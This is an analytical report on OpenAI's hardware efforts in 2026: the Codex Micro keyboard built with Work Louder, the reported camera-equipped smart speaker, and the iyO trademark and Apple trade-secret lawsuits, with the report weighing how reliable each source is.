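The idea for the keyboard came from OpenAI's merchandise team, according to *OpenAI's first hardware device debuted at $230* (Forlini, 2026). The team runs Supply Co., an online shop that began as a place for employees to get company-branded clothing and other items. OpenAI briefly opened it to the public in December 2025, and social media users mocked the hoodies and tote bags. Mike Di Genova, a co-founder of the small keyboard company Work Louder, told Forlini that the criticism made OpenAI want to "step up their merch game". OpenAI contacted him later that month, and the two companies settled on a concept within a few months.

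Most of the Codex Micro came from an existing Work Louder product. The company's Creator Micro 2 has the same casing, according to Vaughan, and OpenAI's listing gives the contents of the box as a "Creator Micro". Work Louder manufactured the keyboard, and the listing describes it as "Designed with Work Louder".

The Next Web's *OpenAI's first hardware is a macro pad for Codex coders* (2026) judged before the launch that OpenAI was mostly supplying a logo and default commands. That seems slightly unfair, since the status lights depend on live information from Codex. But OpenAI left much of the work of selling the keyboard to others. Under OpenAI's *Customer Service Policy*, Work Louder handles support and warranty claims, and Saddle Point, LLC is the merchant of record, the business formally responsible for taking the customer's payment.

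### Release and sellout

OpenAI's developer account first showed the keyboard on X on 29 June, in a short video of a small square device glowing in different colours. The caption gave the date 15 July. The video showed enough of the product to count as an unveiling, though The Next Web called it a teaser. *OpenAI überrascht mit erster eigener Hardware* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that by 3 July OpenAI had also shown the keyboard at the AI Engineer World's Fair, an industry event.

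KNTS reported in *OpenAI launches $230 Codex Micro to control AI agents* that orders opened on 15 July, with an estimated shipping date of 24 July. The day of the first delivery is unclear. Forlini wrote on 27 July that all the keyboards were "out in the wild", and by 14 August buyers were on Work Louder's website discussing a fault. Strictly speaking, OpenAI had therefore shipped a hardware product within about a month of unveiling it.

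The keyboard sold out in about 12 hours. Neither company would disclose how many OpenAI had ordered, though Di Genova, who is not a neutral judge of the order's size, said "they purchased a lot" and had expected the stock to last at least a month. Without the number, the sellout is weak evidence of demand. Vaughan cites OpenAI's claim that 5 million developers were using Codex every week in July. A stock of 5,000 keyboards, for example, would have sold out if one in a thousand of those developers had bought one.

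Resale prices fell quickly. The highest completed eBay sale Forlini found was for $1,250 on 16 July, when the seller probably did not have the keyboard yet. Prices were around $800 to $1,000 over the following week and about $450 by 27 July. The $1,850 in her headline was only an asking price. She thought buyers wanted the keyboard as a collectible, which would explain why a few paid so much at the start.

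OpenAI had no plans to restock the Codex Micro, but Work Louder was selling a version with the Codex features and without OpenAI's branding.

### What programmers and buyers thought

Programmers' first reactions were mostly hostile. TechRadar's *What is the Codex Micro?* found hardly anyone on Reddit who planned to buy one, and some users asked whether it was an April Fool's joke. "It honestly feels like a prank and not a real product," one wrote. They were reacting to an announcement, and few if any could have tried the keyboard.

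Price was a common complaint. One Reddit user said a programmable keyboard with a knob was available for $18. Vaughan points out that a cheap macro pad can reproduce the shortcuts but not the live status lights. KNTS makes a fairer comparison with Work Louder's Creator Micro 2, which started at $174 for the Bluetooth model. On that basis, buyers paid $56 more for the Codex features, the branding and additional keycaps.

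The lights' value depends on how someone works. The Gadgeteer (2026) recommended the keyboard to people who already run several Codex sessions and repeat the same actions all day, and told occasional users to skip it. Vaughan reached much the same conclusion. Axios's reporter rarely used more than one agent at a time but still liked the idea of a lit key that showed when a job needed attention.

To The Next Web, a board of extra buttons seemed like a step backwards, because programmers adopted tools like Codex so that they could describe what they wanted in plain language. Amir (2026), in *OpenAI teams with Work Louder to launch Codex-native keyboard*, questioned OpenAI's priorities, since the head of its applications business had told staff only weeks earlier not to be distracted by "side quests".

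Comments from the keyboard's owners are harder to find, and the most detailed ones are complaints to the manufacturer. In *Codex Micro keyboard has become unusable after firmware update*, a buyer described losing the connection to Codex every few hours. Restarting the computer fixed it. Another buyer complained on Work Louder's feedback board that the dial had broken off in a briefcase and that the part underneath was cheap. People tend to post on support boards when they have problems, so two posts cannot show how reliable the keyboard is.

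At least a few programmers on the same board saw a use for the lights, even if they did not want to use Codex. One customer asked whether the Creator Micro 2 could show the status of agents from a different coding tool, "the way the Agent Keys work on the Codex Micro". Another wanted similar buttons for a program called OpenChamber.

Altman was still promoting the keyboard on 31 October, when he gave Codex Micros to executives from Samsung companies at a training centre in Yongin, South Korea (Nam, 2026, *OpenAI CEO's Codex keyboard gift to Samsung presidents draws attention*). He said the keyboard reflected the idea that people may no longer need a full one once they can talk to computers. It was still sold out the next day, so OpenAI had either kept some back or ordered more.

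Di Genova's story about unpopular hoodies is a more convincing account of why OpenAI made the Codex Micro than Altman's explanation, because Di Genova was there when the project began. Altman makes the keyboard sound like part of a plan for the future of computing, but he may have given it that meaning afterwards.

### Whether it keeps the January promise

The keyboard fits a literal reading of Lehane's timeline, since it is a physical product with OpenAI's name on it and went on sale two weeks into the second half of the year. New Atlas' *OpenAI launches Codex Micro hardware for AI coding* accurately calls it the company's first hardware product.

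The keyboard is very unlikely to be what Lehane had in mind, though. When he spoke in January, OpenAI had been in touch with Di Genova for a few weeks at most, and the two companies probably had not settled on a design. A policy chief would have had little reason to count an unfinished merchandise project among the company's big attractions for the year. Axios, which conducted the interview, wrote on 15 July that the keyboard was "not the consumer hardware device slated to come out this year". Two weeks earlier, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's finance chief had said the device with Ive should arrive by the end of 2026. OpenAI called the keyboard a "limited-run collaboration", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Codex Micro Keyboard Is Already Out of Stock* (2026).

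The keyboard is also an accessory for programmers that needs a computer and a screen, so it is unlikely to reduce people's dependence on screens as Altman and Ive had hoped. Figma, a design software company, had already released its own Work Louder pad, and few people would say that Figma had therefore built a consumer device.

There is no evidence that Ive's team worked on the keyboard. Forlini calls it "completely separate" from the device Ive is designing, and The Next Web, eWeek and KNTS also treat them as different projects. OpenAI's listing credits only Work Louder. Someone at LoveFrom may have seen or approved the keyboard, given the firm's design role at OpenAI, but the existing casing left little for an industrial designer to do.

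Forlini suggests an indirect connection, calling the keyboard a "testing ground" for two ideas behind the Ive project, physical hardware and voice. She reports that OpenAI's staff regularly discuss buyers' feedback in a Slack channel that includes Di Genova. Some of that feedback may reach Ive's team. But a programmer holding down a button to talk to Codex at a desk uses voice very differently from a family talking to a speaker at home. OpenAI may not have learned much about making hardware either, since Work Louder built the keyboard and handles broken units.

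## The smart speaker described in press reports

Almost every description of the speaker comes from three articles, one published by The Information in February and two by Bloomberg in July and August. Most other outlets retold these articles, so many stories depend on a few unnamed people. In July, Brockman would neither confirm nor deny that the speaker existed.

### How the description developed

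In January, The Information mentioned a speaker only as one of several ideas OpenAI had discussed. On 20 February, its reporters Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu wrote that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker. Two people with knowledge of the speaker said it would probably cost $200 to $300 and let people buy things using facial recognition similar to Apple's Face ID. One of the two said it would have a camera that could take in its surroundings, such as items on a nearby table. Another source, with knowledge of the wider plans, said more than 200 people were working on OpenAI's devices.

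The speaker would not ship before February 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Particle News' *Report Says OpenAI Is Building a Camera Smart Speaker* mentions a recent court filing that also ruled out a release before late February 2027. The date is better supported than the price, although The Information may have taken the date from that filing.

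Bloomberg's first article appeared on 14 July, four days after Apple sued OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI's First Device To Be Movable, Screenless Speaker To Challenge Apple* reprints it in full. Bloomberg cited "people familiar with the matter", without saying how many, and described a screenless speaker with a rechargeable battery and mechanical parts that move on their own. OpenAI aimed to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, though the lawsuit could change that. Bloomberg gave no price, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

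These people told Bloomberg what OpenAI believed about the speaker, including that it was unlikely to violate Apple's trade secrets. They were presumably close to the company and had a good reason to stress how little the speaker resembled an Apple product. They would probably know whether it has a battery, but their claim that it can connect with people "on a humanlike level" is much less reliable, because that is what OpenAI hopes buyers will feel.

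A week later, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) cited its own source, who said that OpenAI had finalised the design of its first device. Bloomberg had described the product as still under development, but both can be true because a company may settle a design long before it can manufacture the product reliably. By then the hardware team had more than 400 employees, about twice the number in February.

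On 6 August, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the speaker would look like a doughnut, be about as big as a hockey puck and cost around $300 to $400, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026). It would be easy to carry in one hand. The casing would use a premium metal, and lights would show when the speaker was listening.

Notebookcheck says the hole in the middle would make the speaker easier to grip, and gives a diameter of about 7.6 centimetres, the same as a standard ice hockey puck. The figure may be a conversion of Bloomberg's puck comparison, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a leaked measurement.

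Gurman's article came out the day OpenAI said it was "building something entirely new and different from anything at Apple". Bloomberg reported that Apple had not come close to launching such a speaker, and MacRumors thought this supported OpenAI's position. One of the site's readers suspected OpenAI of leaking the details to draw attention away from the lawsuit. This is unproven, but if Gurman's sources came from OpenAI, his article isn't independent support for the company's defence.

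No substantially new description of the speaker seems to have appeared between September and early December, although a short or paywalled report would be easy to miss. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple's trade-secret case is "a mess"* reports that Apple's lawsuit has delayed and complicated the hardware work but gives no new release date, so Bloomberg's August account is still the most recent detailed description.

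### Where the reports agree and differ

| | The Information, 20 February | Bloomberg, 14 July | Bloomberg, 6 August | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form factor | Smart speaker with a camera | Screenless, rechargeable speaker with a camera and moving parts | The same, shaped like a doughnut and about the size of a hockey puck | **Agree** on a speaker with a camera; later reports add detail |
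| Price | $200 to $300 | None given | $300 to $400 | **Changed or in conflict** |
| Timing | Ships in February 2027 at the earliest | Unveiling in 2026, release in 2027 | Unveiling in 2026, release in 2027 | **Agree** on 2027; Bloomberg adds the 2026 unveiling |

The best evidence for the speaker is that two news organisations with their own reporters, The Information and Bloomberg, each described OpenAI's first device as a speaker with a camera, in reports five months apart. Bloomberg's August article adds less support than a report from a third newsroom would, because Gurman may have relied on some of the same sources as in July.

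The two price ranges meet only at $300. OpenAI may have raised its planned price after February, perhaps because of the metal casing or the moving parts, or one set of sources may have been wrong. Companies can change a price much later than they can change a casing. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026), a summary from late July, combined Bloomberg's new description with The Information's old price, so readers could have thought that the moving parts and the $200 starting price came from the same source.

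According to the same summary, the release slipped from 2026 to early 2027. The original date fits Altman's internal goal of shipping by the end of 2026. The slip had happened by February, so Apple's July lawsuit cannot have caused it.

### How it would work

The speaker would let its owner talk to ChatGPT to ask questions, play music, answer messages and control smart-home appliances. Amazon's Echo speakers, which run the Alexa assistant, already do most of this.

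Bloomberg's sources expected conversation with the speaker to be better. It would use GPT-Live, the voice model OpenAI introduced in July, which can listen and talk at the same time. The model also makes acknowledging sounds, such as "mhmm", while a person is speaking. Someone following a recipe could interrupt an instruction to say she has no butter, and the speaker could change its answer without finishing the instruction first.

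The speaker would use its camera and other sensors to gather information about its surroundings. In the same kitchen, the cook might hold up a jar and ask whether she could use it instead of butter. The Information's source also mentioned nearby conversations, which the speaker would presumably pick up through its microphones. That would be more intrusive than answering a question, because the people talking might not be addressing the speaker.

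The speaker would learn about its owner over time, partly from personal information such as emails. OpenAI wants it to anticipate people's needs and speak up without being asked. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) describes an example from an internal presentation, in which the speaker suggests going to bed early because its owner has a meeting in the morning.

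To do this, the speaker would need to find the meeting in an email or a calendar, detect that the user was still up, and predict that a suggestion would be welcome. An ordinary assistant can already remind people about a meeting if they ask it to, but this speaker would have to make the suggestion without being asked. The prediction is probably the hardest part, since a speaker that gives good advice at the wrong moment would soon become annoying.

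A speaker in a shared home could also reveal private information. Emails usually belong to one person, but everyone in the room can hear a speaker, and it might mention its owner's medical appointment in front of guests. Facial recognition could help by identifying who is in the room, but The Information described the feature only as a way to approve purchases.

A device this small probably couldn't run OpenAI's most advanced models by itself, so it would have to send at least some requests to the company's servers. One of the most important things still unknown about the speaker is how much video or sound it would send out of the house.

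### What "movable" means

The speaker, which Bloomberg called "movable", has a battery that makes it portable. In Bloomberg's example, a person takes it to the laundry room while doing chores, then to the kitchen for help with cooking, and later to a bedroom to play music. The owner could also leave it plugged in. According to Cult of Mac, Gurman wrote that the speaker would work in different positions, including in a user's hand or on a nightstand.

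Some parts of the speaker would move by themselves. According to the July article, they were meant to create a sense that the speaker "is alive and not just an object responding to commands". According to the August article, they would also help show when the speaker was responding. The speaker has no screen to show this, so it needs another signal, and a moving part is easier to notice across a room than a small light.

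Neither ability would let the speaker travel around the house, so its owner would have to carry it to another room. Mitchell (2026), however, in *OpenAI's First Device Is a Screenless Smart Speaker That Moves*, told readers to imagine an AI presence that "can physically follow you as you chat". She conceded that Bloomberg had not explained how the speaker moved, but still concluded that it could reposition itself. Bloomberg's July text mentions no wheels or legs, and it lists home robots separately, as a product that had interested OpenAI.

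Horne's phrase "half-speaker, half-robot" was a fair joke about the moving parts, but Mitchell used it to support her claim. It is unclear, even from the August description of a doughnut, which parts would move or how far. They might tilt, turn or open.

### The lamp, the glasses and other devices

OpenAI was also working on a smart lamp and considering smart glasses, according to The Information's February report. Other outlets disagreed about the lamp's timing. MacRumors wrote that neither product would be ready before 2028, but Reuters gave 2028 only for mass production of the glasses. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera* also applied the date to the glasses and described the lamp as a prototype with no confirmed release date.

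In February, only the speaker had moved beyond the early stages, and OpenAI could still cancel the other products. By July, Bloomberg counted roughly five products in development. Smart Pikachu had given the same number in January, but the two lists may have contained different products. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI eventually wanted to make a mobile AI device to replace the smartphone and had explored wearables, including a pendant.

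The February report also said OpenAI employees had complained that LoveFrom was secretive and slow to revise its designs. Ive made the final call on almost every design choice, and OpenAI's engineers then had to turn the designs into working products. This arrangement could delay any of the devices, but if Forlini and Herrera's source was right, the speaker had passed that stage by July.

### Reactions to the leaks

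Many early reactions compared the speaker with familiar products. The headline of *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* (Wallace, 2026) described it as "more like an Alexa beater than an iPhone killer". Altman and Ive had invited the comparison with the iPhone by promising a new kind of computer, and Bloomberg's sources still called the speaker a computer built for AI. But most people will see a device that plays music and turns off the lights as a smart speaker.

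The speaker's price of $300 to $400 is a problem. Outlook Business pointed out that it is well above the cost of mainstream Alexa and Google Nest speakers. Amazon and Google have also added newer AI to their products, so OpenAI cannot count on competing with the limited assistants of a few years ago.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* that critics praised Google's latest speaker for its more natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions and got confused. OpenAI's speaker could have similar strengths and problems. GPT-Live may do better, but people put up with an app that misunderstands them partly because they can see the mistake and type a correction, which they could not do with OpenAI's speaker.

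#### The Humane pin

"Who knows, it could be successful like the Humane pin," a MacRumors reader wrote in August, in what was then the highest-rated comment on the article about the doughnut. Humane's AI Pin was a voice assistant that clipped onto a shirt. Two former Apple employees created it, and the company raised $241 million. When the pin came out in 2024, reviewers criticised it for slow performance and overheating. HP later bought Humane for $116 million, less than half of what it had raised, and discontinued the pin.

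The comparison is partly fair because OpenAI also wants people to pay for a separate device mainly to talk to an AI, which they could do on a phone. Another reader argued that designers such as Ive are fascinated by the challenge of working without a screen, while ordinary people don't care about it.

The pin's worst technical faults are less relevant to a speaker. Humane had to fit a computer and a battery into something light enough to wear on a shirt, where heat is especially uncomfortable. A speaker can be heavier, stay plugged in and use the home's internet connection. OpenAI also starts with a very large number of ChatGPT users, whereas Humane had to persuade people to try an unfamiliar assistant.

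The speaker may behave more like ElliQ, a companion device for older adults that Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested as a comparison. Intuition Robotics released ElliQ in 2022. It looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and starts conversations several times a day with a joke or a question. It also keeps track of appointments and health information. ElliQ shows that a company can build and sell such a device, but an older person who wants companionship may welcome interruptions that would irritate a busy parent. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI's intended customers are busy people who want to be more productive.

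#### A camera and a personality at home

The camera drew the most hostile comments. One MacRumors reader wrote in July, "I’m not giving OpenAI a permanent camera," and 59 others had voted for the comment by the time the page was saved in October. In February, readers had also mocked the bedtime example, with one asking, "Paying $300 for a robot to tell me to go to bed?" Commenters on an Apple news site are hardly a fair sample of the public, and some already disliked Altman, but their objection to a camera at home does not depend on how well the speaker works.

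Elena Wagenmans, who runs a company that makes an AI necklace, told Forlini and Herrera that people feel uncomfortable when they have to wonder whether a device is recording them. She has a commercial interest in saying this, since her necklace has no "always-on" mode, but her point is a good one. It applies especially to visitors, who have not agreed to be recorded and may not know what the doughnut-shaped device is. A light that shows when the speaker is listening would help them only if they knew what it meant.

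A personality that makes the speaker seem alive might also make its owners more willing to confide in it. Whether that would be an advantage or a serious danger depends on whether OpenAI protected what they said. Gary Sheng, the founder of an AI agency, told the same reporters that a "beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit". Forlini and Herrera connected his remark to Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, when OpenAI's board accused him of not being "consistently candid".

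#### The case for the speaker

The speaker could be useful even to someone who already has ChatGPT on a phone. People often want help when their hands are wet or full, and a camera on the kitchen counter would let them ask about what is in front of them without unlocking a phone. Because the speaker has a battery, it could serve several rooms, which makes the price seem a little less extravagant. It could also help people who want to spend less time on their phones. Clive Grinyer, a longtime friend of Ive, told Forlini and Herrera that he thinks Ive feels some responsibility for what happened after the iPhone.

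OpenAI reaches most people through phones and computers that other companies control. With its own speaker, it could decide how ChatGPT appears and give customers a reason to stay even if a rival's model were just as good. The analyst Anshel Sag told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI had to build hardware because AI companies need to control the user experience. That control isn't a reason for anyone to spend $300, and Sag thought OpenAI's biggest challenge was making something compelling enough for people to buy.

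Shares in Sonos, which makes home speakers, fell by more than 10 per cent in late trading after the July report, then recovered part of the loss. The traders, like the readers and analysts, were responding to a description of the speaker. None of these critics or supporters had reported using it, so their views are better evidence of what people want from such a device than of whether OpenAI has made a good one.

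### From a wearable to a speaker

In January, many people expected a wearable device, although OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, had told a court in 2025 that the first device was "not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device", according to NewsNation's *AI device startup that sued OpenAI and Jony Ive*. On the day Lehane spoke in Davos, Miller (2026), in *OpenAI's Upcoming Hardware Device*, described the coming product as a "screenless wearable", and the Sweetpea leak had just described earbuds in detail.

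The speaker fits Tan's statement much better than the earbuds do. OpenAI may still be developing earbuds, and MacRumors listed them in July among possible later products. But Sweetpea was supposed to come out in September and didn't.

The speaker is a closer match for the pocket-sized assistant that Altman described to his staff in May 2025. Both lack a screen and respond to their surroundings, and a speaker the size of a hockey puck would fit in a coat pocket or beside a laptop. MacRumors assumed in February that they were the same product. The main difference is where people would use them. Altman spoke of a device aware of its owner's whole life, whereas the speaker Bloomberg described is meant to stay at home and would miss whatever happened elsewhere. Either OpenAI narrowed the idea as it turned a prototype into a product, or Altman had in mind another device in the family.

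## What the iyO and Apple lawsuits disclosed

The start-up iyO sued in June 2025 to stop OpenAI from using the name "io", which sounds exactly like "iyO". Tan ruled out a wearable while OpenAI was defending itself in that lawsuit. Over the eight months after iyO sued, OpenAI's side told the court more about the device's schedule than Altman and Ive had told the public. Apple's trade secrets lawsuit, filed in July 2026, is much larger but has revealed very little about what OpenAI is building.

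### The dispute over "io"

iyO, spelled "IYO" in its press release (IYO, 2025), is a venture-funded start-up that came out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Its latest product at the time, the iyO One, was a voice-controlled computer worn on the ear and used to answer emails or search the internet. The company pronounces its name "Eye-Oh". When Altman and Ive announced that a company called io would make AI hardware for OpenAI, iyO gained a far richer rival whose name sounded the same as its own.

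iyO filed its complaint on 9 June 2025, according to The Fashion Law's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc*. It accused OpenAI, io, Altman and Ive of wilfully infringing its registered trademark.

A case like this depends on whether customers are likely to be confused about who makes a product, so iyO did not have to show that anyone had copied its technology. OpenAI had little to argue about the names, but it could argue that the products were different, because people are less likely to confuse two companies that sell very different things. That gave its executives a reason to describe an unfinished device under oath.

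Judge Trina Thompson granted a temporary restraining order against the name on 20 June. Such orders normally last 14 days at most, but this one lasted much longer, so the appeal court treated it as a preliminary injunction, which restrains one side until the court decides the case.

OpenAI appealed, arguing that the case was premature because nobody could yet buy a product called io. Three Ninth Circuit judges rejected that argument on 3 December in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). They held that a company can infringe a trademark before it sells anything, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Trademark Injunction Against OpenAI Company* (2025). The 21 May film was meant to build anticipation for io's first product, and the judges thought the film itself could count as an infringing advertisement.

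This reasoning applies to an unveiling as much as to a sale. If OpenAI had presented a speaker called io in the autumn of 2026, it could have infringed the trademark without delivering any. But the judges were deciding only whether iyO's case was strong enough to justify a temporary order, and they made no final finding of infringement.

### What Tan and Hankey swore

Tan wrote in his declaration that the prototype Altman had praised in the film was "at least a year away from being offered for sale" and that its design was not final, as 9to5Mac quotes him. He also ruled out an in-ear or wearable device, and Fortune (2025) confirms his wording.

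Tan ruled out wearables altogether, which also excluded pins, pendants and glasses. This was more than the case strictly required, since iyO sold a computer for the ear and he could have ruled out only an in-ear device.

Evans Hankey, io's co-founder, declared more narrowly that io had "no current plans to offer a custom-molded earpiece product". This did not rule out an ordinary earbud, or a custom-moulded one later.

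9to5Mac noticed that Tan's statement was also carefully limited. It covered one prototype as it stood in June 2025, and he did not need to mention anything else OpenAI might be developing, so the Sweetpea earbuds, if they exist, would not make his declaration false. He also did not say what the prototype was. A pen, a speaker and a pocket-sized assistant would all have fitted his description, which is probably why journalists kept reporting all three.

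The declaration also led to another lawsuit. Tan disclosed that he had talked to an engineer named Sargent, who had since left iyO, and iyO sued Sargent in July 2025. In March 2026, it added Tan as a defendant in the main case.

### The date given in court

Tan's phrase "at least a year away" gave an earliest date and did not commit io to a release in 2026. The phrase changed as others repeated it. According to Daily Journal, the appeal judges wrote that the product "will be released in at least a year", which sounds more like a forecast. IPWatchdog wrote in its summary that io intended to release it in 2026. The judges or IPWatchdog may have taken that year from the film, in which Altman and Ive spoke of sharing their work "next year".

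In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly gave the court a more precise date, saying that its first device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027 and that it would not use the name io for its hardware. This evidence is second-hand, from news accounts of the filing, including one by Particle News.

OpenAI had a reason to stress how far off the product was, because a judge is less likely to grant an urgent order against a product nobody can buy for another year. But it had little reason to invent the date, because iyO could have accused it of misleading the court if it had then shipped the device in November 2026. The date is therefore quite good evidence that OpenAI would not ship earlier, though it doesn't indicate that the device would be ready in March.

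Each statement put the first sale at least a year after the date OpenAI's side made it. Tan's earliest date was June 2026, and the statement eight months later moved it to the end of February 2027. Tan had never said that the device would be ready in June 2026, so the delay is better measured from Altman's goal of shipping by the end of that year, which makes it at least two months.

### What the date meant for Lehane's promise

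OpenAI gave the court this date within weeks of Lehane's interview in Davos. The filing concerned only shipping, so it did not rule out the unveiling he had described. OpenAI could no longer deliver the device to customers in 2026, though it could in theory have taken orders in December for delivery in March.

The filing also superseded the January articles that had predicted the device would go on sale that year. Lehane's refusal to commit to sales now looks better informed, and he may already have known about the 2027 date.

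His unveiling still made sense on the new schedule. If OpenAI had shown the device between September and December, the first delivery would have been at least two to six months away. Apple left a similar gap with the first iPhone, which it showed in January 2007 and began selling that June. A company selling an unfamiliar kind of product has good reason to explain it early, and one that plans to ship in the spring may also want to show it before Christmas, when people are choosing between other speakers.

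### How the iyO case continued

iyO continued the dispute after OpenAI decided to drop the name, and asked for a new preliminary injunction on 20 February, according to an April order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). It supported the request with a consumer survey by an expert, Mark Keegan, who found total confusion of 62.3 per cent. Surveys of this kind normally subtract the confusion measured in a control group, and the total does not show how much would remain.

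iyO kept fighting over the name after its opponent had given it up. A company that voluntarily stops using a name can start again, but a court order would have made the change binding. iyO had also widened the case on 13 March with an amended complaint that added trade secret claims and brought in Tan and OpenAI OpCo, one of OpenAI's companies.

By late July the two sides had reached an agreement in principle. Mendes (2026), in *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks*, reported that Thompson had granted a seven-day pause so that they could finish it. No completed settlement seems to have been reported by 6 December. The companies may have settled quietly, in which case no court will decide whether OpenAI infringed the trademark or took anything from iyO.

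### Apple's complaint

Apple sued on 10 July 2026, while OpenAI was still in dispute with iyO. Apple's 41-page complaint to the federal court in San Jose, California (Apple, 2026) named two former Apple employees, Tan and Chang Liu, along with io Products and two OpenAI entities. Apple claimed that all of them misappropriated its trade secrets and that Tan and Liu also broke their employment agreements. It asked for damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

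Tan had spent 24 years at Apple. Liu had been an electrical engineer there for eight years and joined OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February 2026, and that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Forlini and Herrera gave a similar figure for OpenAI's whole hardware team in July, but the two groups may not be the same people.

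According to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*, Apple alleges a "coordinated scheme" to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. The information at issue covers product design, manufacturing, components, testing and the supply chain. Most of this would be useful to anyone making a portable electronic product, whether a phone or a speaker, so the list reveals almost nothing about OpenAI's device.

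OpenAI denies the allegations. It says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit and argues that Apple is trying to discourage people from leaving for a competitor. California law makes most agreements not to work for a rival unenforceable, so Apple generally cannot forbid its engineers to join OpenAI, but it can sue over confidential information they take with them.

Confidential information can be hard to separate from ordinary skill. An engineer who has designed circuit boards for Apple may design them for OpenAI, but may not bring along Apple's unpublished test results. Job interviews can involve both, because candidates naturally describe their past work. Apple accuses the defendants of conspiring to extract secrets from its former employees, while OpenAI, quoted in Claims Journal, says that Apple is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation".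 Much may depend on whether OpenAI's interviewers were asking about candidates' abilities or about Apple's plans.

The dates give OpenAI a partial defence. Altman said in November 2025 that the prototypes were ready, and Liu did not arrive until January 2026. Anything Liu brought would have come too late for those prototypes, although it could have helped with later versions or manufacturing. This defence does not apply to Tan, who had been at io from the start.

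### From the injunction request to an agreement

On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction barring OpenAI, Tan and Liu from obtaining, using or disclosing Apple's confidential information. It also asked for documents on an accelerated schedule and sworn testimony from both men, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. Apple also proposed a forensic inspection, in which specialists examine computers and accounts for copied or deleted files.

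Apple was not asking the court to ban OpenAI's device. But if part of the device had depended on Apple's information, an injunction could have forced OpenAI to redesign it, which might have taken a long time.

In September, Apple pressed for an early look at the device. It argued that secrets and engineering know-how might be impossible to recover once OpenAI had built them into a commercial product, according to World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI’s mystery hardware*. The argument has some force, because several hundred engineers would still remember what was in a file after a court ordered the company to return it.

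The request also suggests that Apple had not yet been able to compare OpenAI's device with its own products. Two months into the case, Apple's claim that OpenAI was exploiting its secrets seems to have rested on what former employees had allegedly taken or said, and on how OpenAI could use it. An inspection might have shown whether the claim was true, but the public would probably have learned little, since courts usually let companies keep unreleased products confidential.

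On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reported that Apple also won access to testimony from OpenAI employees, but did not get everything it had asked for.

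At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. He was less comfortable with the inspection, and told Apple that searching every device and file store containing its secrets sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would look only at a small number of employees, saying OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400.

The court issued no injunction because Apple and OpenAI reached a deal first. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to collect forensic images (complete copies of a device's storage) from 14 employees, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Those 14 employees are about 3 per cent of the former Apple staff that Apple counted at OpenAI.

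Davila approved the agreement on 16 October. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information and not to destroy evidence. They had 14 days to submit the images for inspection by Apple's expert. Davila then declared the injunction request moot.

Apple got much of what an injunction would have given it, and a judge can punish OpenAI for breaking an agreement he has approved. OpenAI avoided a formal finding that Apple was likely to win, which a preliminary injunction usually requires, and did not admit taking anything. A company with no Apple secrets would lose almost nothing by promising not to use them, and a guilty one could make the same promise to avoid a worse order, so the promise is poor evidence of whether OpenAI took any.

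The Dispute Index lists no term that would stop OpenAI from developing, unveiling or selling a device. It also noted in late October that no court had ruled on whether anyone took Apple's trade secrets, and none seems to have ruled on it by 6 December. OpenAI had separately asked Davila to dismiss the whole case, but both companies were still making new accusations by the end of November.

### OpenAI's accusations against Apple

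A few hours before the October hearing, OpenAI made a similar allegation to the court about a former employee who had come from Apple and later returned there. OpenAI said this person had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts, then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

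OpenAI said the files contained images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and information about suppliers. If OpenAI had manufacturing data and suppliers, the project had gone beyond sketches, which fits Forlini and Herrera's July report that the design was final. But the description is too general to show how close OpenAI was to production, and it does not identify the device.

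Apple replied that its policies forbid using a former employer's confidential information and that it had found no evidence for the claim. It accused OpenAI of trying to distract the court. The timing of the allegation helped OpenAI, which was about to face a judge who leaned towards Apple, but that doesn't make the allegation false. If it is true, Apple's executives may have seen plans for the same hardware that its lawyers were asking the court to let them examine.

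OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 27 November, according to Business Quarter's *OpenAI countersues Apple over trade secrets* (2026). They include trade secret theft, interference with contracts and unfair competition. OpenAI also objects to Apple's employment agreements as too restrictive, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Apple rejected the allegations and maintained that OpenAI employees had deliberately accessed and used its confidential technology.

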